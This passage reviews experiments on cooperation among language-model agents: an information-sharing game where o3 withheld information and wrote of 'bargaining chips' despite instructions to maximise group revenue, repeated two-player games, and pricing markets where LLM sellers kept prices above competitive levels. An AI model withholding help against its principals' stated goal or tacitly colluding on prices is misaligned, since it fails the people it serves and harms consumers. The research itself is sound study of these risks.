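In a game designed by Yadav and colleagues, ten copies of the same model work together for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, many of which other agents hold. Agents can request information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending costs nothing and a finished task pays only the agent that submits it, but the instructions tell all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. Yadav and colleagues call withholding information a cooperation failure. Unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, withholding gains the agent nothing.

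To find the attainable output, the experiment used a simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits at once. It completed 204 tasks, close to the 200 expected if each of the ten agents finishes two tasks every two rounds.

They then tested the models in two more conditions. In one, software made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for information and submit their tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks. The last column gives the response rate, which is the percentage of requests that agents answered truthfully when nothing was automated.

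| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 77 |

OpenAI's o3 does almost perfectly when software answers its requests, so it can evidently ask for information and submit tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem, since it shares information well when asked but does badly even when every request gets an answer.

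Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly fail by withholding or delaying information. The evidence is less clear for the two smaller models. Automating the requests cut o3-mini's output from 50 to 17 per cent, which suggests that automation did more than remove work from the agents. Perhaps it overwhelmed them with requests. The agents also still had to submit their own tasks. With requests automated, o3 submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks it had all the information for, so withholding does not explain all of the shortfall.

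The agents' private notes support the diagnosis that o3 was unwilling to share. About 39 per cent of its notes contained language about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". For o3-mini, the figure was 0.1 per cent. An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, but the effect of payments also supports the diagnosis. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a small bonus for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, while o3-mini's rose by only 20 per cent. GPT-5-mini improved more when the prompt spelled out the best steps than when it received the bonus, which suggests that unwillingness was not its only problem.

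The response rate alone would have been a poor guide to task completion. GPT-4.1-mini answered 77 per cent of requests, yet the group completed hardly any tasks. The effect of withholding compounds because each task needs four pieces. If each request has an independent 60 per cent chance of an answer, all four pieces arrive at the first attempt only 13 per cent of the time. The response rate also depends on how one counts. The main results give o3-mini a rate of 95 per cent, while an appendix gives 70.5 per cent for what appear to be the same runs.

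### Counting runs, not rounds

Once prices have settled, another 50 rounds add very little information. Lee ran each type of market 20 times for 200 rounds, then divided the last 150 rounds of every run into three blocks. Differences between runs accounted for 75 to 99 per cent of the variation in the collusion index, so the 60 blocks for each market type provide about as much information as 20 to 24 independent runs. If prices have stopped moving, treating the last 50 rounds as independent makes the standard error about seven times too small. Sellers in the same run are not independent observations either, because they react to one another.

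Lee therefore compares whole runs. To get a margin of error, Lee draws 20 runs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculates their average, doing this 10,000 times to see how much the average varies. To compare two types of market, Lee shuffles the runs between them and checks how often a difference as large as the real one appears by chance. The later experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* reused the same 12 environment histories in every condition, so no condition could look better just because it had easier circumstances.

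Averages are especially misleading when runs have very different outcomes. In one of Lee's four-seller markets, the mean collusion index was 0.72 and the median was 0.87. Sixteen of the 20 runs ended near the monopoly outcome, while the other four got stuck at a price of 3.00. A plot of every run shows the split immediately.

Even 20 runs can be too few. Lee did ten on each of two consecutive days, and in one type of market the average index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. Lee found no such difference in the other ten types of market, so this one could be due to chance, but a provider may also have changed a model overnight.

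Researchers also need to compare agents with random play, calculated separately for each group size. *The Coordination Gap* does this with a score that is 0 for random play and 100 per cent for perfect alternation. Its Q-learning agents scored −32 per cent in pairs and −7 per cent in groups of ten. The larger groups scored higher because random play with ten agents is already close to zero on alternation before rescaling, which left the learners less room to fall below it, and not because they took turns better.

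## Language models in two-player games with fixed payoffs

The ten-round games of Akata and colleagues set the pattern for later experiments with language models. Affonso, for instance, reused the structure of their prompts in 2026. The models Akata and colleagues tested are now old. Their 2023 preprint covered only OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, and the 2025 article added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B.

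Every model played every other model and a copy of itself, as both first and second player. All the games were 2 × 2, meaning two players with two options each. The options had neutral names such as J and F, and the models answered with a single letter. Akata and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which minimizes random variation in a model's answers, so repeating a prompt should give nearly the same game.

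The published version reports 1,224 games in total, the same number as the preprint. That total fits three models, which form nine pairings of 136 games each. Five models would form 25 pairings and play 3,400 games, so the published total is probably left over from the earlier version.

### Scores in six families of games

Akata and colleagues sorted the games into six families. The table gives the average scores:

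| Family | What the players face | GPT-4 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both | 0.992 | 0.878–0.988 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, and both lose if both do | 0.871 | 0.731–0.841 |
| Unfair | One player can always win by playing properly | 0.836 | 0.641–0.833 |
| Cyclic | No pair of fixed choices is stable | 0.806 | 0.634–0.793 |
| Biased | Both gain by matching but prefer different options | 0.798 | 0.629–0.794 |
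| Second-best | Both do better by accepting their second-best outcome | 0.763 | 0.473–0.735 |

The score is the points a model earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely in its favour. In the price table from the first section, that maximum is 10 per round, which a seller earns only if the other earns 0. Two sellers who always cooperate therefore score 0.8 each, and two who always defect score 0.5 each.

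GPT-4's score of 0.798 in biased games, the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes, reflects the payoffs it earned, not just how often the players matched. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a player can score 0.80 by matching in every round and getting its favourite in a third of them, or by matching on its favourite in 80 per cent of rounds and failing to match in the rest. Players who match in every round and take turns getting their favourite score 0.85, so a pair can coordinate perfectly and still score below 1.

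The scores also cannot show which family of games a model plays best, because when both players play an equilibrium, each scores 1 in a typical win–win game but only 0.5 in the price table. The scores are more useful for comparing models within a family. GPT-4 came first in every family, although it led Claude 2 by only 0.004 in biased games. The evidence that GPT-4 has trouble coordinating comes mainly from a closer study of two games.

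### GPT-4 after a single defection

In the first detailed study, the models played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the price table. They played against one another and against three simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

GPT-4 cooperated in round one against the program that defected once, then defected nine times in a row, earning 90 points to the program's 10. Akata and colleagues then changed the order and names of the options, expressed the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points, tried two cover stories, stated explicit goals and lengthened the game, but GPT-4 stayed unforgiving. When they varied the option names and units, both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds, except in two versions that used coins.

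Information about the other player made more difference. When told that the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three if it was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish", but "selfish" is hard to justify from this game. GPT-4 was told that there were ten rounds, and defecting in all of them is the equilibrium, so a selfish player and a player who had only worked out the equilibrium would act alike. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection can be the optimal choice here.

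Selfishness does not explain some of their other results well. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the program that always cooperated, and two copies of GPT-4 did the same with each other. A selfish player would at least have defected in round ten, earning 82 points instead of 80, and could have earned 100 against the program by defecting in every round. Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 each defected against the program in nine of ten rounds and earned 98.

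GPT-4's play looks most like grim trigger. In further tests, it didn't change its play in the final round or respond to the probability that the game would continue. Akata and colleagues suggest it may be unable to use backward induction. The best evidence for selfishness is the version of the game in which GPT-4 knew its partner's plan and exploited that knowledge, but even there it was playing the equilibrium strategy.

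### GPT-4 with a partner who takes turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so the two matched in only five and GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 if it had alternated too.

GPT-4 would have done better by acting selfishly, because when the partner is about to choose the other option, matching gives a payoff of 7 and insisting on the favourite gives 0. Changing the labels, the units or the cover story did not fix the failure. When Akata and colleagues shifted the payoffs step by step until the other option became GPT-4's favourite, GPT-4 switched to always choosing that one.

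GPT-4 yielded more to some partners than to others. When its partner was a program that always chose its own preferred option, GPT-4 chose that option in six of ten rounds as first player and in none as second player. Two copies of GPT-4 made matching choices in six of ten rounds. These figures seem to come from single games, so they are weaker evidence than the result with the alternating partner, which held in many versions.

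GPT-4 could evidently follow the alternation, but did not use it when choosing. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next choice during the game, its predictions were correct from round five onwards. They were correct from round three when it watched the same game as an outsider.

GPT-4 alternated from round five when prompted to predict the other player's move before making its own, a method called social chain-of-thought prompting. It matched the program in eight of ten rounds, which is worth 71 points instead of 50.

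The prompt also helped with human partners. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of each game. Participants knew they might face a person or a machine, but all of them played GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prediction step increased matches and participants' earnings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation but did not significantly change participants' earnings. Participants were also more likely to think GPT-4 was human when it used the prediction step.

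People don't always take turns either. *The Coordination Gap* describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone on a related game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two players must avoid each other and one destination pays more. Turn-taking was much more common when players could watch each other move before committing to a destination. GPT-4 had to choose without seeing its partner's move, so it is fairest to compare it with people who had to do the same.

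### Cooperation in 25 newer models

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, using 51,906 runs. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five runs per combination. The other nine, which Affonso classes as frontier models, played only fixed programs, with one run per combination. Affonso used a temperature of 1, so the models' answers could vary between runs.

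The cooperation rates in the table are averages over ten games, only four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The others include a game about contributing to a public good and one about sharing a restaurant bill. The last two columns give the percentage of rounds in which a model cooperated after its partner had just cooperated or defected.

| Model | Developer | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection |
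|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
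| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Affonso emphasises the 48-fold difference between the highest and lowest rates, but the two models with those rates faced different opponents, because Claude Opus 4.6 never played another language model. Comparing the rates after cooperation is fairer, and the gap between them is just as striking.

Affonso also concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation. This fits Anthropic's four frontier models, whose cooperation rates all fall between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, but the rates for OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent. Trends over time are hard to separate from the effect of size. Affonso reports that cooperation at OpenAI fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller product line. Across successive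 Mini models, the rate still fell sharply, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 28.5 in version 2.5 and 56.8 in version 3.

GPT-4 is not among the 25 models, so an exact before-and-after comparison is impossible, but two changes are fairly clear. Unlike GPT-4, several newer models change their behaviour in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate dropped to zero in that round, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1 per cent in round nine to 1.5 per cent in round ten. Anthropic's models have also changed. Claude 2 defected nine times in ten against a program that always cooperated, whereas the company's frontier models in Affonso's study cooperated with such a program in every round.

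It is less clear whether newer models are more forgiving. Twenty of the 25 cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time after a partner's defection, but tit-for-tat and grim-trigger players would both score zero on this measure. The two strategies differ only once the partner has returned to cooperation, and Affonso's figures take account of only the previous round. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder" and Claude Opus 4.6 a "strict reciprocator", although the two models differed very little in forgiveness. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after 8 of 179.

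### Newer results on the Battle of the Sexes

Affonso finds that models differ much less on coordination, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. These scores combine six games, including matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Affonso gives no separate result for the Battle of the Sexes, so the comparison doesn't show whether newer models have learned to take turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still relies on GPT-4's result to show that models coordinate badly.

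The other evidence is mixed. In *FAIRGAME*, Claude 3.5 was matching almost every time by the end of the game. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports results that vary widely with the model and the language of the prompt. Without messages between players, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick improved only modestly at matching over the rounds.

The most detailed newer results come from *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), in which four open models played a 50-round game where player A preferred Opera and player B preferred Football. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, three of the four made the same choice as a copy of themselves in almost every round, nearly always Opera. Eleven of the twelve pairings of different models also settled mostly or entirely on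 Opera, whichever model was player A. When the models reasoned before choosing, player B chose Football more persistently and the players matched less reliably.

These models have the opposite problem to GPT-4. They coordinate, but the same player always gives way. Taking turns would split the payoffs equally without changing the total, so a score based on joint earnings would not show this inequality.

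Player B may have chosen Opera because it was the first option in the prompt, rather than to give way. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that they cannot separate the two explanations. The order of options can matter a lot. Akata and colleagues left several smaller open models out of their main experiments because these chose whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Do models recognise the textbook games?

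The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned how people usually play it, or which answer is considered correct. Its play would then be weak evidence of how it would act in an unfamiliar market with the same incentives.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by removing the familiar features of the game one after another. Their first prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, stated its equilibrium and called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". The table gives player A's cooperation rate, in per cent, when the model answered without reasoning:

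| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Game not named | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Not named, payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Options called "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". With neutral labels and the same incentives, they cooperated about half the time or less. The smallest model seemed to play the equilibrium in the first version, but it cooperated far more once the prompt no longer named the game, so its apparently rational play depended on recognising the Prisoner's Dilemma.

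Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which option the smallest model favoured after each of its 32 layers. With the original labels, the model's preference shifted strongly towards cooperation in the later layers, then partly shifted back in the last layer. When the options were labelled "Circle" and "Square", this late shift towards cooperation disappeared.

The same models still did not reliably play equilibrium strategies in 48 games with neutral labels and random payoffs. Six of the games were social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in those the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5 72B's overall choice frequencies were close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of the 48 games, and Llama 3 70B's were close in none.

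Affonso, like Akata and colleagues, labelled the options with neutral letters, so the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" cannot explain their results. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls the options blue and yellow and never names the game. But a model may still recognise a game from its rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses as a game of choosing numbers that add up to 15. Summaries of the models' reasoning often named the original game anyway, and the models played most of the disguised versions about as well as the originals.

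A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes a mistake. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, with twelve open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. One game was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40.

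Bin Tareaf showed the responders a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only the model with special training in reasoning set its acceptance threshold correctly. Two models moved theirs toward the correct value but not far enough, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never showed a clear threshold. Another set its threshold where people usually do in the original game. This would be expected if the model was repeating its training data, while the other failures look more like difficulty with the payoffs. Larger models may do better.

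Listing the two options in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 percentage points. Order also mattered in a game in which 24 agents met in pairs and tried to agree on one name from a list of ten. At first, all agents saw the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long for seven of eight models and became unreliable for the eighth. The shared order had apparently served as a focal point.

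*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about these games instead of repeating remembered play. Its tournaments put models in situations that cannot have appeared in earlier competitions, such as matches against rival language models, and the models' written explanations refer to the opponent's behaviour and the time left. The new situations are weak evidence, because a model that has memorised tit-for-tat can use it against any opponent. The explanations are better evidence, although a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

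Changing the payoffs within one game gives better evidence that models respond to incentives. In *FAIRGAME*, every model defected more on average under harsher Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and less under milder ones, as theory predicts. But play also changed with the language of the prompt, which doesn't affect the payoffs. A single cooperation rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will do in a market. Whether the model cooperates more or less when one payoff changes is probably a better guide.

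## Two sellers setting prices round after round

Sellers in a real market choose from a range of prices, so they can cooperate a little or a lot. Many now leave the choice to software. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, and Fish and colleagues list their work among the empirical studies that support concerns about collusion. Petrol prices alone can't show whether software keeps prices high because it has learned that rivals retaliate against price cuts or because it hasn't learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations with laboratory experiments.

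### Q-learning sellers and the forced price cut

The first detailed experiments used Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues let two sellers choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller remembered only the two prices of the previous round, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price to learn about. The sellers began by choosing at random and experimented less over time. A run ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. With medium settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average, or about 19 months at one price a minute.

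The average collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast the sellers learned and how much they experimented. It was 0.85 across 1,000 runs of the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. The sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs. The other runs ended with two different prices or a repeating cycle.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until play had settled, then forced one seller to charge whatever price would earn it the most in a single round. After that round, they let both programs continue as before. The other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to 1.54, which is still above the Nash price of 1.47. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the deviating seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per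 cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

After a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round before they returned to the old price. This is evidence against the idea that prices return to their old level without any punishment. The programs never learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that sellers who experiment at random will sooner or later undercut by accident, and grim trigger would then trap both in a price war.

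Two further tests removed the conditions that punishment needs. Sellers with no memory cannot react to a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Sellers that put little weight on future profits are not deterred by a later reaction. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of the remaining 0.16 could come from the coarse list of prices, which did not include the exact Nash price. At even lower discount factors the index rose slightly, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount factor also affects how fast the sellers learn.

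### Two prompts in the same market

Critics doubted that firms would ever use such programs. Fish and colleagues, citing *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel and other works, name two barriers: the algorithms need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues put two in the same market for 300 rounds.

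They first tested five models as the only seller in a market. Only the June 2023 version of GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. After round 100, it almost always earned at least 99 per cent of the maximum profit.

In the two-seller market, each agent sees its own notes and the history of both sellers' prices, but not the competitor's notes or profits. Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions, called P1 and P2. Both start with the same text, which makes long-run profit the top priority, and both then ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in what follows:

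- P1 repeats that the goal is profit and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- P2 allows risky or aggressive experiments and mentions that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also asks the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

Each version had 21 runs, in which both sellers used the same prompt. Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, each in a third of the runs, in case the model treats $1.50 differently from $15.

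Prices in the last 50 rounds were above the Nash price under both prompts. They were much higher under P1, and sometimes higher than the monopoly price. Profits under P1 were close to the maximum the sellers could earn together. Fish and colleagues plot the P1 runs without stating an average, but they give averages for P2 and for two later experiments. The collusion index in the last column is calculated here from the average profits:

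| | Runs | Average price | Median price | Average profit | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash benchmark | – | 1.47 | – | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with P2 | 21 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with P2, earlier profit preferred | 12 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1 | 21 | 1.79 | 1.72 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | – | 1.92 | – | 33.75 | 1 |

A shop owner could easily have written either prompt. Unlike P1, P2 includes the fact that pricing below the competitor typically sells more, which might explain the lower prices under P2. To check, Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting typically sells more. Agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the sentence in P2 gave the model no new information, though it may have drawn attention to undercutting.

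When a P1 agent competed with a P2 agent, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the P1 agent charged more than the P2 agent and earned less. A firm whose prompt favours high prices can therefore earn less than a competitor with a slightly different prompt. This might discourage firms from using prompts like P1, unless most sellers copy the same popular prompt.

Wording had a similar effect in an auction where two bidders valued an item equally and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. If the bidders compete, each should bid almost the item's full value. Agents did so when told in their prompt that higher bids win more often, and they earned 0.6 per cent of the item's value per round. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid well below the full value and earned 11.5 per cent. Each version of the prompt had 12 runs.

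### Noise, unequal demand and a newer model

In the first check, Fish and colleagues varied demand at random from round to round and told the agents that market conditions were changing. Prices stayed above the Nash price, and P1 agents again charged more than P2 agents. But the noise was mild, changing sales by only 3 to 4 per cent under the demand formula when both sellers charge 1.80. Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning with shocks three and five times as large, and the collusion index fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with the smaller shocks and to 0.70 with the larger ones.

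In the second check, one seller had a better product. Both sellers still charged more than their Nash prices, and the one with the better product charged and earned more than the other. With 12 runs per prompt, the difference between P1 and P2 was in the same direction as before but only marginally significant.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and set its reasoning effort to "high". Price and profit both ended up roughly halfway between the benchmarks, as the table shows. The tendency has persisted through two years of model development, but profits are further from the monopoly level than they were with GPT-4 and the same prompt. Prices must also have differed considerably between runs, sellers or rounds, because two sellers who both charged the average price of 1.79 would earn about 32.5 each, rather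 than the average profit of 27.2. Fish and colleagues did not run GPT-5.2 with P2, so it is unclear whether the prompt's wording matters as much for newer models.

Another experiment used a version of P2 which said that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", which should make the agents value the future less. Impatient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high, and experiments with people have found this effect, but GPT-4's prices hardly changed. This is weaker evidence against strategic behaviour than it looks, because the quoted statement is true of any seller whose discount factor is below 1, and a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 still has a strong reason to avoid a price war.

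### How strongly the agents react to each other

For high prices to be collusion in the narrow sense, sellers must respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices. Fish and colleagues looked for such responses in rounds 101 to 300 with a regression that predicts an agent's price from both sellers' prices in the round before:

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × competitor's last price

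Each seller in each run has its own constant, so the estimates reflect changes within a run. The coefficient b measures the reaction to the competitor, and a measures how long a price change lasts.

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (a) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Competitor's last price (b) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

Under prompt P1, an agent charges about 1 cent less after its competitor charges 10 cents less, and part of that reduction carries over to later rounds. Under P2, the reduction is about a fifth of a cent and only marginally significant. Fish and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is consistent with rewards and punishments, which are stronger under P1, the prompt that produces higher prices.

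These reactions seem too mild to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently lowers its price to 1.61. The P1 estimates imply that the other eventually lowers its price by about a fifth as much (0.103/(1 − 0.484)), to about 1.76. Under the demand formula, the seller that undercut then earns about 34.8 per round, up from 32.7. The Q-learning sellers reacted far more strongly.

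The comparison is not quite fair, because the regression describes small price changes in ordinary play. An agent might respond much more sharply to a sudden large cut. Forcing one seller to make such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would better test whether undercutting a language model is profitable.

### Changing an agent's notes

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models write down their plans, which researchers can use as evidence. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and searched for "price war" or "pricing war". Only 239 sentences contained either phrase, and 60 per cent of those came from P1 runs. They then used software to compare the sentences' meanings, and 221 of the 239 were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one.

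The P1 agents wrote more about price wars and charged more, but the writing might not have affected the price. Fish and colleagues developed a method called implantation to test this. They selected three sentences from the P1 plans, one of which begins "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They reset a finished run to just before one of the rounds from 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with one of these sentences and emptied its insights file. They left the price history unchanged and compared the agent's next price with the one it had set in the original run. Repeating this for every combination of three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 rounds gave 3,024 comparisons.

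The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 9 per cent of the distance between the Nash price and the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with four sentences in favour of undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038:

| Implanted sentences | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

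Emptying the insights file could have changed prices by itself, but it can't explain why the two sets of sentences moved prices in opposite directions. Both versions used the same histories and an empty insights file, so the difference between them, 0.077, is probably the better measure of the sentences' effect.

Fish and colleagues infer from the smaller increase in P1 runs that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their notes did not mention one. The increase may instead have been smaller because P1 agents were already charging more, which left their prices less room to rise and more room to fall. The significance tests also seem to treat the comparisons as independent, although they all come from the same 42 runs, so the margins of error are probably too small.

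### High prices by strategy or by mistake

Algorithms can reach high prices even when they cannot punish each other. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose quantities instead of prices. The firms held back output even more without memory or any weight on future profits than with both.

A small example shows how such a mistake can last. Suppose two Q-learning sellers with no memory and a discount factor of 0 face the payoffs from the price table. Their early experiments happened to coincide, so each has learned a value of 8 for the high price and 5 for the low price, and both charge the high price. A seller that tries the low price alone earns 10, but with a learning rate of 0.15, its estimate for the low price rises only to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 = 5.75. The seller has to try the low price six times before that estimate exceeds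 8. If the sellers stop experimenting before then, both keep charging the high price, even though either would gain by undercutting.

One cause of this mistake is too little experimentation. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that operate batteries and showed that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. Calvano and several of his co-authors have since accepted, in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design, and they studied how the amount and type of exploration affect this.

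The other cause is the learning rule. In the example, a seller updates only the value of the price it has just charged, so its estimate for the other price can be badly out of date. According to *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024), Banchio and Mantegazza offer one explanation of this type, a numerical bias towards cooperation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that Q-learning sellers can behave very differently when given the information that lower prices sell more.

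Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, report a clear example of sellers keeping prices high by mistake. They tested the UCB algorithm, which favours prices that might still prove highly profitable and learns only from its own profits. Two copies stayed near the highest possible price, although either could have earned far more by undercutting the other. UCB does not use the other seller's price, so it cannot punish a price cut.

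If high prices are a mistake, a smarter competitor can exploit it. In simulations, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms do exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and they suggest that better algorithms may sometimes solve the problem. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, sellers had little left to exploit once learning had finished. In half of the runs, neither seller could have gained by changing its strategy, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 per cent. Together with the forced price cuts and the tests without memory or patience, this is good evidence that strategy, rather than a mistake, kept prices high in that experiment, though the conclusion does not carry over to other algorithms.

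Language models avoid the mistake in the example, at least in that form, because they have no table of values to go out of date, can see both sellers' past prices, and already know that lower prices increase sales. But they could make a related mistake. In the sample prompt from Fish and colleagues, both agents cut their prices from 1.85 to 1.80 at the same time, and one agent's profit fell from 33.35 to 32.66. If it had made the cut alone, its profit would have risen to about 35.3. An agent that looks only at its own prices and profits would wrongly conclude that cutting its price reduces its profit.

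Agents given P1 may also experiment too little, because P1's warning against anything that harms profits may discourage them from testing low prices. When Fish and colleagues grouped the sentences in the plans by topic, P1 plans more often dealt with keeping prices in a profitable range, and P2 plans more often dealt with exploring and undercutting. In the P1 runs that ended above the monopoly price, the sellers clearly made some error, because both would have earned more by lowering their prices together.

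The implantation test shows that changing the notes moves the price in the direction their content suggests. It is weaker evidence about why the model normally charges high prices. The implanted sentences give a reason, but they also advise against drastic price drops or constant undercutting, and an agent that simply follows this advice will charge more whether or not it expects retaliation. A better test would implant a warning that the competitor retaliates, without any advice about what to charge. The experiment also measured only the next price, in the first 13 rounds, and not the prices the sellers eventually settled on.

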